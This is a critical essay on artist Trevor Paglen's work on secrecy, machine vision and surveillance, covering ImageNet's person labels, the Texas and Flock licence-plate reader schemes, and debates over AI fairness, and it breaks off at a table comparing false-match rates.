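# Trevor Paglen on machine vision, surveillance and the limits of AI fairness

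## Paglen's path from secret military sites to machine vision, up to 2015

Trevor Paglen (born 1974) is an American artist and geographer who studies the bases, aircraft, cables and software that governments and companies use for surveillance. Since the mid-2010s, much of his work has concerned machine vision, which engineers usually call computer vision: software that detects, measures or labels what is in an image. Paglen argues that machine vision serves police, state and corporate power, and that no program for sorting people into categories can be neutral. He also argues that companies and states collect images to make money from daily life and control it.

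Paglen is one of the few artists who get a hearing in debates about AI, partly because of his earlier investigations of CIA flights, classified bases and the internet cables that American intelligence tapped. He also works with the software himself. His studio wrote a programming language that turns the output of machine vision tools back into pictures, as he told the photography historian Sarah Miller in a 2024 interview for *Aperture* magazine. In 2017 he won a MacArthur fellowship, a $625,000 grant with no conditions attached (MacArthur Foundation, *Artist and Geographer Trevor Paglen*, 2017). The foundation chose him for his work on covert government projects and on human rights under mass surveillance, according to its longer profile, *Trevor Paglen*. In *Invisible Visual Culture*, the image theorist W. J. T. Mitchell (2026) finds Paglen's 2026 book *How to See Like a Machine* exaggerated,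 but credits Paglen's art with some of the deepest insights into surveillance that he knows.

### Secrecy as a problem in geography

Paglen studied music, worked as a sound engineer and took a master's degree in fine art in Chicago before he began a doctorate in geography at the University of California, Berkeley. He says in Domus' *Trevor Paglen has photographed drones and secret bases* (2026) that he wanted his art to be more rigorous. He told the magazine GOOD that he was researching prisons, using US Geological Survey images to examine remote land, when he noticed that some of the images were missing. Several of the gaps lay over military airfields and test ranges in the American West, and the gaps led him to his subject at Berkeley.

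His dissertation dealt with military secrecy. It started from the geographical premise that a secret programme has to happen somewhere, so it needs land, buildings, staff and money, and each of these leaves traces. Rhizome's *The Underground Geographer*, an early notice of the research, describes it as a study of the landscapes that classified spending produces. One of Paglen's works from 2006 is a simple example of this approach. He could not enter a secret air force base in the desert, so he pointed a telescope at the airport from the roof of a Las Vegas hotel and filmed workers coming off the planes that carry them to and from the base.

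He applied the same reasoning to "extraordinary rendition", in which the CIA seized terrorism suspects and flew them to secret prisons or to other governments for interrogation. Because the planes could not be hidden, Paglen could follow their movements to find out where the prisoners went. He also interviewed former prisoners. With the journalist A. C. Thompson he published *Torture Taxi* (2006), which Scripps College's short biography, *Trevor Paglen*, presents as the first book to describe the programme systematically. In the interview *Trevor Paglen*, he told Seidl (2026) that he was puzzled why the CIA paid for so large a system of prisons when killing people would have been so much easier. One plain answer is that the CIA wanted to question them. Paglen sees the Obama administration's later turn to drone strikes as a switch to the easier policy of killing suspects.

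Finding the physical and institutional system behind something hidden, and then asking who paid for it and why, is the habit of mind he later brought to AI. It has strengths and weaknesses, and a specialist pointed out both early on. Steven Aftergood (2009), in *Viewing Secrecy Through “Blank Spots on the Map”*, reviewed Paglen's second major investigation, *Blank Spots on the Map* (2009), for the Federation of American Scientists, where Aftergood tracked government secrecy. He quotes Paglen's case for the method, that geography "helps make the subject more real", and then lists errors. Paglen described as classified some budget categories that had been out of use for years. He gave no credit to Glenn Campbell, an independent researcher who had mapped the Groom Lake base in Nevada and tracked its commuter flights some fifteen years before him. (Aftergood slipped too. He disputed Paglen's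 figure of four million people with security clearances, and later conceded that it was roughly right.)

Aftergood's last objection is more fundamental than these points of detail. Paglen treats the National Reconnaissance Office, which builds American spy satellites, as an instrument of domination, and the people who expose its secrets as servants of the public good. But elected representatives authorise and fund the agency, so Aftergood asks whether it might protect liberty and whether exposing it might undermine a democratic decision. He does not insist that this is so, but complains that Paglen never considers the possibility in the book. The complaint is fair, and it also applies to Paglen's writing on AI, because knowing who paid for a system is not enough to determine whether it is justified.

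### Cables, buildings and budgets

Paglen's photographs worked at the edge of what a camera can record. For the series *Limit Telephotography*, he photographed military bases through lenses made for astronomy, in one case from twenty miles away, and the heat and dust of the desert air blurred the buildings into bands of colour. Stallabrass (2011), writing in the journal *October*, read the "limits" of the title as limits of democracy and of what can be known, as well as of sight. The drone pictures that followed are mostly sky. Paglen took them on large sheets of film from the side of the highway near Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where crews fly armed drones by satellite link. He recalled in a podcast interview with the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, that the person making his prints mistook the tiny drones for dust and began retouching them out.

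In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked a large store of files from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts communications. The filmmaker Laura Poitras, one of the first people Snowden contacted, asked Paglen to help make sense of them, and he contributed research and camera work to her documentary *Citizenfour* (2014). The files included lists of the coastal stations where the NSA had placed sensors on internet cables. Paglen photographed the sea at those places, then learned to dive, searched the seabed with a team, and found cables. He concluded that the internet is thoroughly physical. He told EFF that the idea owed much to its lawsuits of the 2000s, in which Mark Klein, a telephone technician, had testified about a specific room containing specific equipment on a specific cable.

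He put the point most directly in a text that The Intercept (2014) published with his night photographs of three intelligence agencies, taken from a rented helicopter. For months, newspapers had illustrated the Snowden story with one old official picture of the NSA's headquarters. Paglen released his images free for any use. He listed beside them the budget requests that Snowden's files had revealed: $10.8 billion for the NSA, $10.3 billion for the National Reconnaissance Office and $4.9 billion for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and aerial images. The photographs prove very little on their own. A lit office block at night could belong to a private company, and Paglen himself acknowledges that an untrained eye can't tell what a spy satellite is for by looking at it. The evidence is in the documents and the fieldwork, and the photographs give people an image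 to connect with it.

Some of the objects he photographed were cameras themselves. For one picture he worked out when a military satellite would cross the sky above a Nevada lake that a government survey photographer had recorded in 1867, and left his shutter open as it passed. "In a way, the landscape is also taking a picture of me," he says in Smithsonian magazine's 2018 profile, *This Artist Dwells in the Clandestine World of Classified Secrets and Surveillance*. He had been following facial recognition since the late 2000s, when it was only beginning to work. He described this to Miller as a change from looking at infrastructure to looking at things that look back.

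### How a machine vision system works

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers that record brightness and colour. Turning those numbers into a word such as "chair" usually takes four steps. ImageNet, a large collection of pictures that researchers assembled between 2009 and 2011, illustrates the first two.

1. Collect images. The makers of ImageNet took a list of nouns from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning, and gathered pictures for each noun from the internet.
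2. Label them. Workers whom the researchers hired online, for small payments, sorted the pictures under the nouns. The result was a training set of fourteen million images in more than 20,000 categories, by the count in Cothrel's *Trevor Paglen’s “How To See Like a Machine” Shows and Tells* (2026).
3. Train a classifier, a program that assigns an image to one of a set of categories. For each picture the program gives every category a probability. If it gives probability *p* to the label that the worker chose, the standard penalty is −log *p*: about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9, and about 2.3 when *p* is 0.1. The training procedure then shifts the program's internal numbers slightly, in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this many millions of times.
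4. Apply the classifier to new images. It returns the category with the highest probability, and someone decides what to do with the answer: sort a photo album, open a gate, stop a car.

Two features of this procedure matter for Paglen's later arguments. Training treats whatever label the worker picked as correct. And a basic classifier can choose only among the categories on its list, so it assigns one of those labels even to a picture of something else, sometimes with high confidence.

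Before neural networks became standard, programmers chose what the computer should measure. The earliest example Paglen knows of is the work of Woody Bledsoe, who ran a Palo Alto firm called Panoramic Research in the early 1960s. This kind of system reduces each face to a short list of distances between fixed points, such as the corners of the eyes and the mouth. To identify a new face, the program compares its list with those on file and picks the closest match. Bledsoe needed a model of a typical head to measure against. Paglen told EFF that Bledsoe photographed the people in his laboratory, all of them white men, and averaged their measurements. Paglen later rebuilt this average as a sculpture about five feet tall, *The Standard Head*.

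A neural network doesn't use a list of distances. It passes the grid of numbers through many layers of simple calculations, and training sets the strength of every connection between them. Early layers typically end up responding to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to combinations such as an eye or a wheel. No programmer picks these features. The idea was decades old, and Paglen dates its success to about 2012, when researchers had enough training images and computing power to make it work. A network is harder to criticise than a list of twenty facial distances, which anyone can read and object to, because it holds millions of numbers with no names. Critics can still look through the training set.

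Paglen asked the same questions about Bledsoe's project that he had asked about the CIA's planes. He told EFF that the CIA had funded it. When research revived in the 1990s, the American military paid for it, and the laboratories mostly used police mugshots and pictures of people who worked at military bases around Washington. He concludes that facial recognition has its foundations in intelligence work, in the faces of prisoners and in phrenology, the nineteenth-century practice of reading character from the shape of the skull. The first two are claims about funding and sources, and they show what the sponsors wanted and whose consent nobody sought. The link to phrenology is looser, because phrenologists claimed to know what sort of person someone was, while Bledsoe wanted to identify people, which a system can do without judging their character. The comparison fits much better with software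 that claims to read emotion or character from a face.

People who argue about such systems use four terms, often loosely. Bias is a system's tendency to treat or describe some groups worse than others, as when a face matcher makes more mistakes with dark-skinned women than with light-skinned men. AI fairness is the research and practice of measuring and reducing this unequal treatment, for instance by comparing error rates between groups and adding the kinds of faces that a training set lacks. AI ethics is the wider debate, in universities, companies and campaigns, about the present harms and proper uses of AI, including whether anyone should build a given system at all. AI safety is work to keep AI systems, especially very capable ones, from causing serious harm or escaping human control. A camera that read every number plate in a city with perfect accuracy would pass most tests of fairness,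 but it would still raise an ethical question because it would let the police follow every driver.

### Farocki's operational images

Paglen took the theory behind this work from the German filmmaker Harun Farocki (1944–2014). He had borrowed from Farocki before, in his 2006 video of the Las Vegas workers, which is a homage to Farocki's film about workers leaving a factory. In the early 2000s Farocki made *Eye/Machine*, a series of video works, from footage generated by industrial robots, missiles and tracking systems. He called such footage operational images, because it is part of a process rather than a depiction made for a viewer. For example, the camera in a guided missile produces images so that the guidance system can correct the missile's course.

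The word had earlier had a rather different meaning for Farocki. Holert (2026), in *Beneath the Information, the Operation*, quotes a pseudonymous 1968 article in which the young Farocki preferred "operative" books on Latin America to merely informative ones because they would help readers take part in a struggle. Thirty years later he used nearly the same word for pictures that steer weapons.

Paglen spent much of 2014 working on machine vision. In the spring he wrote a series of posts about "seeing machines", which Fotomuseum Winterthur announced in *Trevor Paglen and the Seeing Machines* (2014) as covering everything from iPhones to military targeting. He widened the term "photography" to include machines that see for other machines. *Hacking the Vision Machine* (Dernbach, 2014) argued that Paglen and Harun Farocki both hack the images surveillance organisations use to exercise control.

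In *Operational Images*, published in the journal *e-flux* in November, a few months after Farocki's death, Paglen (2014) set out what he had learned from Farocki and what he thought had changed since. He begins by admitting that *Eye/Machine III* had baffled him. The screen showed arrows, dashes and green boxes moving over grainy footage, and he could not see why they deserved attention. Later he decided that Farocki had noticed that images had begun to do things in the world instead of only representing it. Paglen's examples are cameras that check goods on a production line, number-plate readers, systems that follow shoppers around a supermarket, and pattern recognition in military drones.

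Paglen then corrects Farocki. Paglen had spent about six months trying to plan an up-to-date *Eye/Machine*, making scores of calls and emails to the laboratories and companies that produce such images, but found almost nothing to film. He realised that the green boxes had always been for people. A program that tracks a car needs only the coordinates, and engineers add a box around the car when somebody wants to watch. Farocki's work therefore consisted of operational images in a version for human eyes, and Paglen reports that by 2014 the makers seldom produced that version.

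He is right on the technical point, which is the most useful part of the essay, but he gives less support for his larger claims. He writes that most of the world's images are now, or soon will be, made by machines for machines, but he offers no count and does not name the companies he approached. People also remain more involved than he suggests. Surveillance towers on the border between the United States and Mexico, for example, pass much of their data from machine to machine, but they also convert some of it into maps and camera views that show agents where to go. Paglen's line that images now "have their fingers on the trigger" also overlooks the people involved. The armed drones he photographed over Nevada had human crews, who answered to commanders. The omission is odd because his method had been to find the institution and the budget behind the machine.

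The failed project changed the problem Paglen was working on. Guards make a secret base hard to see, but a patient person with a telescope can get round them. No vantage point reveals the working images of a license plate reader, because the system works without anyone viewing them. Paglen ended the essay by saying he did not know how people would learn to see such images and urging other artists to continue Farocki's work. Around the same time, his studio began building machine learning models.

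## Machine vision as police and market power, 2016 to 2018

In 2014 Paglen found that machines produce images nobody looks at. *Invisible Images (Your Pictures Are Looking At You)* (Paglen, 2016), written for the online magazine The New Inquiry, argues that police forces and companies use these images to control people and take money from them. Its main real-world example is a scheme in which Texas police used cameras to collect court fines.

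### From a readable file to a price or a police stop

Paglen begins with a difference between film and digital photography. Neither a person nor a machine can read a roll of exposed film until somebody develops it. Software can read a digital photograph as soon as the camera saves it, but people can see it only when a program displays it on a screen. A company can therefore analyse a photograph that no one ever opens, which Paglen calls machine-to-machine seeing.

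Paglen next argues that software allows surveillance on a larger scale. A police officer can check only so many cars in a shift and has to be paid for it. Software can check each additional image at almost no cost, so a police force can record every passing car instead of a few suspicious ones. His second example is Facebook, whose users were uploading two billion photographs a day to its platforms and whose DeepFace program identified people with over 97 percent accuracy.

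The output of such a program can then set off an alert, a higher price or a police stop. Paglen describes this by saying that "images look at us" and intervene in everyday life. Like his earlier line about images and triggers, the phrase leaves out the people who connected the picture to a database and wrote a rule for what happens after a match.

According to Paglen, institutions gain power over individuals by building a data profile of each person and treating its categories as fixed. The profile covers such things as race, class, address, purchases, habits and friends. The categories have to be fixed because an institution cannot act on an ambiguity. Someone who notices a friend's car outside a clinic can think of a dozen reasons for it, but a program that sets a price or sends an alert needs a yes or a no. Paglen lists municipal fees, insurance rates, advertising and police surveillance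 as uses. The more differences a system records, the more chances someone has to charge people or police them. Paglen thinks the procedure is more dangerous than open propaganda because it looks objective, and he already doubted that better training data would fix the problem.

In a 2017 interview for the website Artspace, Abrams asked Paglen who benefits, and Paglen answered "capital: big corporations, the military, and the police". That is a claim about particular buyers and sellers, so it needs contracts to support it, and there were some in Texas.

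### Vigilant Solutions in Texas

Vigilant Solutions, a Californian company, sold licence plate readers, which are cameras with software that converts a picture of a plate into text and stores it with the time and place. Paglen relied on contracts that the Electronic Frontier Foundation had obtained. As EFF described the deal in January 2016, Vigilant gave police the readers and access to its database of plate sightings for free. In return, the local government gave Vigilant its records of people with warrants for unpaid court fines, which the company turned into a list of wanted plates. When a reader on a patrol car matched a plate on the list, the officer stopped the driver and offered a choice between arrest and paying by card on the spot. Drivers who paid were charged an extra 25 percent, which went to Vigilant. This fee averaged about $125, a company official told the International Business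 Times, which implies a typical debt of around $500. Vigilant also kept the readings of everyone else who drove past.

Paglen's summary agrees with the documents on the exchange, the choice and the fee, but he could have drawn on them further. EFF reported in a follow-up that Vigilant could cancel the arrangement if it felt that an agency was not making its "best efforts" to clear warrants. Officers who made less effort therefore risked losing their equipment. Users of the database also needed Vigilant's written consent to speak to the press about it. In December 2015, Vigilant apologised for sending warrant notices to the wrong people across Texas.

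He was less careful on other points. He dates the contracts to January 2016, but Guadalupe County had been using the system since April 2015 and had collected on more than 4,500 warrants by December. He also writes that towns were in effect selling police surveillance data to private companies. This is fair if he means Vigilant itself, but the evidence is weaker if he means insurers and repossession firms. Ten months before Paglen's essay appeared, EFF had corrected its own article to say that Vigilant generally agreed to share police readings only with other police agencies, and that it sold the readings it gathered itself more freely. EFF still thought the contracts left room for doubt.

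Paglen also leaves out how the scheme fared. The city of Kyle, one of the places in EFF's documents, cancelled its contract by six votes to one in February 2016, before anyone had installed a reader. Councillor Daphne Tenorio told The Texas Tribune (2016) that the plan "really hurts the poor". Fewer than a dozen communities had joined the pilot, and most of the state's largest police departments said they had not signed up, according to The Texas Tribune's *Some Texas Communities Arming Officers With Credit Card Machines* (2016). The abuse of market power was therefore real but small, and in Kyle elected councillors stopped it within weeks of the bad press.

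The scheme had defenders. Some criminal justice reformers supported the state law that allowed roadside card payments, and its sponsor argued that it would keep people out of crowded jails. Kyle's police chief said that a mother with children in the car, for example, would much rather pay than go to jail. Todd Hodnett of Vigilant pointed out that many law firms charged 30 percent to collect the same debts by letter. These are good arguments for drivers who have the money, but they don't help those who lack it and who might have driven past a patrol car unnoticed before the cameras came.

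The Texas plate readers recorded only letters and numbers and did not classify anyone by race, class or character. Poor drivers suffered because of the list of debts, the fee and the threat of jail, which the cameras made it easy to apply to every car on the road. The case is strong evidence for Paglen's point about scale, but much weaker evidence that the categories inside machine vision systems favour the powerful.

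Right after the Texas case, Paglen gives a hypothetical example that he calls "easy to imagine". A Facebook program detects an underage woman drinking beer in a party photograph and reports it to her car insurer, which raises her premium, while a second program searches her past for similar behaviour. In the next paragraph, though, he lists the reckless moment in a photograph alongside the Texas court fees as things that "are being transformed into capital", and adds that a person's health insurance will depend on their baby pictures. He doesn't name any insurer that used photographs in either way.

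### What Bledsoe's funding proves

Paglen's account of facial recognition relies more on history than on current contracts, and above all on the CIA's funding of Woody Bledsoe. After going through Bledsoe's archive, he told Sojit Pejcha in a 2020 interview for *Document* magazine that the money came through front companies and was meant to strengthen the intelligence agencies and the state's power to coerce. He considers this integral to how facial recognition developed.

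The first sponsor's aims don't show what a buyer wants sixty years later. Philosophers call this kind of inference the genetic fallacy. Paglen's own sculpture *Autonomy Cube* (2015) is a counterexample. It is a clear box of computer parts that gives gallery visitors wireless internet through Tor, a network that hides who is visiting which website. Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory developed the technique behind Tor in the 1990s, but Paglen does not conclude from this that his sculpture serves the navy.

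Funding history is better evidence when something connects it to the present, such as when the same kind of customer is still paying or engineers have kept a design made for the original customer. Facial recognition partly meets this condition. Police still use it as the CIA hoped to, to identify people without their consent, but a phone that unlocks for its owner's face uses related methods for a purpose the owner chose. Bledsoe's funding is a good reason to ask who buys the technology now, but only current contracts can show who does.

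### Make-up, safe houses and anonymity

Some artists had tried to defeat the cameras. Adam Harvey designed make-up that confuses facial recognition, clothing that hides body heat and pockets that block a phone's signal. Paglen values these projects because they teach people about the sensors around them, but he calls the approach a losing strategy for two reasons. Researchers add the images that fool a system to its training set, so the next version handles them correctly. Facebook also keeps its photographs, so a disguise has to fool both today's program and any that the company later runs on the same picture.

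The point about stored pictures is the stronger of the two. Training a system on known tricks does not guarantee that it will resist new ones, so new tricks may keep working for a long time. But the disguise in an old photograph can't be updated to fool a newer system. The tricks also protect only the people who keep up with them, and drivers can't lawfully disguise a licence plate.

Similar doubts apply to Paglen's own work. For a 2017 series, he had one program generate pictures of monsters and omens until another program accepted them. He wanted to show how absurdly such systems construct meaning. Reviewing him for the London Review of Books in 2018, Hal Foster remarks that Paglen knows an artist who demonstrates a system's failings may be helping its makers fix them. Foster asks what form criticism should take when exposure no longer has much effect.

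In his 2016 essay, Paglen proposed creating "deliberate inefficiencies" and "safe houses", parts of life that neither the police nor the market can reach. He added that people often find freedom in breaking the law. He did not say who would build these refuges or how. *Exploring the intersection of art, technology, and social issues on Paglen's work* (Roque, 2024) reports a recurring criticism that Paglen exposes problems without offering concrete solutions, which is a fair criticism of the essay.

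Paglen was more definite by 2020, when he told Sojit Pejcha that he dislikes the word privacy because it suggests something each person chooses alone, and that he thinks instead of "anonymity as a public resource". Drivers can't opt out of roadside cameras. Each person's anonymity also depends on everyone else's, because if software can name nearly everyone at a demonstration, the few it can't name are easy to single out.

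He connected this to police inefficiency. Democracies already slow their police down on purpose, he said, by requiring a warrant to tap a phone or search a house. Protest movements have often broken the law, and they could grow partly because the police were unable to pursue every participant. This is a serious argument, but the same inefficiency protected both civil rights marchers and the mobs that attacked them. Paglen offers no rule for how much inefficiency a society should want. Warrants supply part of such a rule, since they restrain the police in general but let them act when a judge sees good reason.

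### Licence plate readers in 2025 and 2026

Plate readers have since spread widely. The most prominent American vendor is now Flock Safety, which put up its first camera in Atlanta in 2017. The company says it has more than 120,000 cameras in over 6,000 communities and records 20 billion plate scans a month, according to The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026). That is nearly 300 times the roughly 70 million scans a month that Vigilant's police database was adding when EFF examined it. Officers can also search for a vehicle without knowing its plate, such as a white minivan with bumper stickers. Paglen was right about the reach of automated looking, but Flock makes its money differently. It rents out cameras for around $3,000 each per year, at taxpayers' expense, and takes no cut of fines.

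The Washington Post found that authorities have charged or accused at least 50 officers of using plate readers for unauthorised purposes. In 26 of the cases, investigators and prosecutors said that officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, former partners, the new partners of former partners, or women they wanted to meet. One Georgia police chief looked up his former girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times, according to search logs. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), a broader list from the Institute for Justice, had 197 incidents by September, including stops of innocent drivers at gunpoint.

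Most of this differs from what Paglen predicted. He described machines reading images for other machines, with people rarely involved, serving the interests of a race or a class. In the stalking cases, the danger came from a man with a password who typed in a plate number for private reasons and against the rules.

Searches that departments ran as official business come closer to his account. Techdirt reported that EFF had analysed logs of searches on Flock's network and found more than 80 agencies using language that stereotyped Romani people. In May 2025 a Texas sheriff's office searched 83,000 cameras, including some in states where abortion is legal, for a woman who it said had given herself an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared she would bleed to death (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*). The Institute for Justice maintains that her abusive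 partner prompted the search.

Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, defended the system in April 2026 by telling an audience that it had helped with more than a million criminal investigations the year before. He also described how police used it to stop a man who had abducted a girl in Tennessee. Flock adds that the offenders are a small share of its 140,000 active users and that its logs help to catch them. It also reports fewer than nine errors per million alerts, according to Watford, writing for the news service Stateline. The quick recovery of a kidnapped child matters. But the million covers every investigation in which Flock says it helped, including those that police would have solved anyway, and the error rate includes only mistakes that somebody reported.

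The logs are also a poor safeguard when officers can write anything in them. In Norfolk, Virginia, the Institute for Justice found that three entries, "cj", "stolen" and "inv", accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" without anyone noticing.

American judges now disagree about the question of scale that Paglen raised. Most have held that police need no warrant to search plate records, since anyone may watch a car on a public road. Judge Sara Hill disagreed in Oklahoma on October 1, 2026. Constantin (2026), in *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional*, reports that a deputy had looked up a car only because it had a California plate, and the system returned more than 50 records of its movements over a month. Hill wrote that people might expect a friend to mention seeing their car last week, but do not expect a stranger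 to produce a log of their last 30 days.

In November Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, rejected this reasoning. He held that the database gives only a "snapshot" of a car at one moment, and that courts may not speculate about what Flock will be able to do later. The word fits a town with three cameras well enough, but fifty sightings across several states are hard to call a snapshot. A court in Norfolk had upheld that city's cameras in January because they do not capture all of a person's movements, according to the Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), which supports the residents' appeal. On that reasoning, a city could make a lawful system unlawful by adding cameras.

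Some legislatures have set limits that look a good deal like Paglen's deliberate inefficiency. Maine and Connecticut let agencies keep plate data for 21 days and New Hampshire for three minutes, according to the ACLU of Rhode Island's *Letter* (2026). A three-minute limit lets police spot a stolen car as it passes but prevents an officer from reconstructing a former girlfriend's movements over a week. It also prevents detectives from tracing a car the day after a murder, a real drawback that Paglen does not discuss.

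Other places have given up the cameras. *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (Smalley, 2026) reports that more than 90 cities and counties ended Flock contracts in August 2026 alone. Around the end of that month, two state governments also restricted the use of Flock. One was Texas, where Vigilant had tried out its roadside fines.

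## Training sets and the case against a fair classifier, 2019 to 2021

The Texas cameras read number plates but did not sort drivers into types of person. To show that the categories inside machine vision systems can themselves do harm, Paglen needed a system that labels people, and ImageNet had thousands of such labels. He examined it with Kate Crawford, who studies the social and political effects of AI. Their essay *Excavating AI*, published in September 2019, describes two years of looking through hundreds of image collections. They launched it alongside an exhibition in Milan, *Training Humans*, and a web application, *ImageNet Roulette*.

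### The labels for people

ImageNet has 21,841 categories, and Crawford and Paglen count 2,833 of these under "person". The ones with the most pictures are bland: "gal" has 1,664, "grandfather" 1,662 and "chief executive officer" 1,614. Many others are jobs, hobbies or nationalities. But the list also includes Bad Person, Failure, Hypocrite, Drug Addict and Kleptomaniac, along with many racist and misogynistic slurs. A child in sunglasses is labelled "failure, loser", a young woman on a beach towel "kleptomaniac", and a pregnant woman asleep on a plane "snob". Assistant professors and associate professors have separate categories, although a photograph of someone's face can't show their rank.

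ImageNet's makers had used the same search engines and online workers for every noun, including "snob". *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), a study by members of the ImageNet team, explains why this went wrong. People tend to answer yes when asked whether a picture shows a given thing, and search engines return the most distinctive pictures for a word even when the word has no particular look. The dataset could therefore include pictures labelled "snob" without anyone believing that snobs are recognisable by sight, but a classifier trained on those pictures would label people as snobs based on how they look.

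### What ImageNet Roulette could show

Leif Ryge, of Paglen's studio, built the application by training a classifier only on the "person" pictures, leaving out proper nouns. When a user uploaded a photograph, a second program looked for faces and passed each one to the classifier. The application then returned the photograph with a box around each face and a label. Every label was a type of person, so the application had no way to indicate that a face reveals nothing about someone's character.

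ImageNet Roulette labelled Paglen a "micro-economist", as Barry reported in *A Politics Of The Image*. It labelled an editor at The Verge a pipe smoker and a flight attendant. Ruiz (2019), in *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images*, found that people of colour fared much worse and often received racist slurs. One Black user got only racial labels, whatever picture they tried.

The experiment showed that a classifier trained on these labels will apply them to people, but not that any system in use was doing so. The annual ImageNet contest, which made the collection famous, used 1,000 categories, and only three were for people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. (Crawford and Paglen write that the contest left out the person category, which is nearly right.) Programs trained on the contest pictures therefore could not label anyone a "kleptomaniac". Paglen later wrote, on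 his studio's page about *ImageNet Roulette*, that the project lets the training set "speak for itself". This is somewhat misleading, because he and Crawford had picked out a part of the collection that researchers seldom used. They did say that ImageNet was usually used for recognising objects, and they called the application a provocation.

### Categories and appearances

From this material Crawford and Paglen conclude that much of the debate about bias "misses the mark". They argue that deleting offensive words or balancing skin tones is not an easy fix, because training data has no neutral or apolitical starting point. They give three arguments for this, which need to be tested separately.

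Crawford and Paglen argue that categories are political because somebody has to decide which differences count. They cite UTKFace, a set of more than 20,000 faces from the University of Tennessee, which records gender as zero or one and race as White, Black, Asian, Indian or "Others". They compare this with apartheid South Africa, where officials sorted the population into four races and reclassified some people several times. The argument is correct, but it doesn't by itself show that a category is objectionable, since somebody also chose the category "apple", which they accept as reasonably uncontroversial. The important question is how a label affects the person who receives it.

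The argument that appearance does not reveal character or identity is stronger, and ImageNet's own team supplied some of the best evidence for it. Yang and colleagues asked online workers to rate, from one to five, how easy it was to picture each of 1,239 inoffensive nouns for people. Only 158 scored four or more. They then trained a neural network on 143 of the categories. It chose the right category 63.8 percent of the time for easily pictured nouns, and was still right 53 percent of the time for the rest. Guessing would have been right less than one percent of the time.

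The category "Ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, scored only 2.5 for ease of picturing, yet the network got 89 percent of its images right because many of them showed old artefacts. The pictures for "Bahamian" mostly showed people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. A classifier can therefore do well in tests on a category that nobody can identify by sight, because the test pictures contain the same stereotype as the training pictures.

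As with Bledsoe's project, none of this is an argument against software that only identifies people. Crawford and Paglen, however, tend to treat both kinds of system as descended from physiognomy, the old practice of judging character from the face.

### IBM's Diversity in Faces

Their remaining argument is that balanced data can make surveillance work better, and their test case came from IBM. Critics had shown that the company's software often failed on darker faces. In *Diversity in Faces*, Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019) responded by measuring nearly a million faces from the photo site Flickr. They noted that existing collections were lopsided. In one standard set, 77 percent of the faces were male and 81 percent had lighter skin. Because faces differ in more ways than age, gender and skin colour, they used ten coding schemes, including ones for the distances between features, symmetry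 and contrast.

Crawford and Paglen object that the people whose Flickr photos were used did not know about it, that measuring heads recalls nineteenth-century race science, and that the project "simply serves to improve the efficiency of surveillance systems". The comparison with race science is unfair, because craniometrists measured skulls to rank people's intelligence, while IBM's researchers wanted to find out which kinds of face a collection lacked. The remark about efficiency is mostly right, but "simply" goes too far, because a more accurate match also benefits someone whom the police would otherwise have mistaken for a suspect.

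The objection about consent gave the companies the most trouble. The effort to reduce bias had needed a million faces, and taking them without asking was the quickest way to get them. People who believed their pictures were in the set sued IBM and several other firms under an Illinois biometric data law. The case against IBM ended by agreement, while Microsoft and Amazon won theirs without a trial, according to Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies*. Google settled after the plaintiffs amended their suit, as Biometric Update reported in *Google settles biometric data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias*.

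### What ImageNet removed

On September 17, 2019, five days after the Milan exhibition opened, ImageNet's team announced that it would remove 600,040 images of people. Yang and colleagues had begun the project a year earlier and had blocked downloads of the full collection since January, but the press credited the artists. Crawford and Paglen were also in touch with the ImageNet researchers, and they thank one of them, Olga Russakovsky, in their acknowledgements.

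Twelve graduate students had reviewed the 2,832 person categories the team counted and marked 1,593 as unsafe. They judged 438 of these offensive in any context and 1,155 offensive in some contexts. ImageNet (2021) announced that by March 2021 the team had removed 2,702 person categories, or 95 percent. It had also made a version of the contest pictures with blurred faces, which worked almost as well for training.

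Crawford and Paglen applauded the 2019 announcement as a first step but doubted that "technical de-biasing" would resolve the deeper problems. Paglen was harsher in his later interview with Miller, saying the industry had just removed anything controversial, with "no fundamental rethinking of the architecture" or of how images relate to concepts.

This is an unfair description of ImageNet. The team removed about 1,100 more categories than it had marked unsafe, so it also dropped harmless nouns, and its ratings of how easily people can picture a word directly test how images relate to concepts. Yang and colleagues also warn that a "safe" label may still be impossible or unethical to infer from a photograph. But Paglen is right that ImageNet kept its basic design, which pairs a noun with pictures that a majority of workers accepted.

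The repair work also required more classification. To find out which groups were missing, the team had workers sort the people in the pictures by gender, skin colour and age. Measuring unequal treatment requires putting people into groups, and the groups are always somewhat crude. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), a collection of 16,256 labelled images for fairness tests, records ethnicity rather than skin tone, partly because Barack Obama's skin tone looked different under different lighting.

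### "A fool's errand"

In 2020 Paglen went further than the joint essay. When Sojit Pejcha asked him about technology that might combat the status quo, he answered that trying to build systems free of such politics is "a fool's errand", because deciding what an image means is a political act. His solution was to stop using machine vision where people can weaponize it. He called racism a fundamental feature of these systems. Sojit Pejcha compared this with police abolition, the view that reform must fail because racism is part of policing. Paglen replied "I totally agree with you" and praised abolition for making people ask what the police are really for.

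He was proposing that certain uses be given up, and also suggesting that reform is impossible. The first is an ordinary policy, and Portland, Oregon, had banned facial recognition by the city and by private entities the week before. The second is far more sweeping, and the ban does not depend on it, because a city can refuse to scan faces at a demonstration even if the scanner works perfectly.

A hypothetical example shows where the sweeping version fails. A camera outside a station compares every passing face with a police watch list. It scans 50,000 people from group A and 50,000 from group B, none of whom is on the list. It wrongly matches 0.1 percent of group A and 1 percent of group B.

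| | False flags, group A | False flags, group B | People scanned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original camera | 50 | 500 | 100,000 |
| Both rates at 0.1 percent | 50 | 50 | 100,000 |
| Both rates at 1 percent | 500 | 500 | 100,000 |

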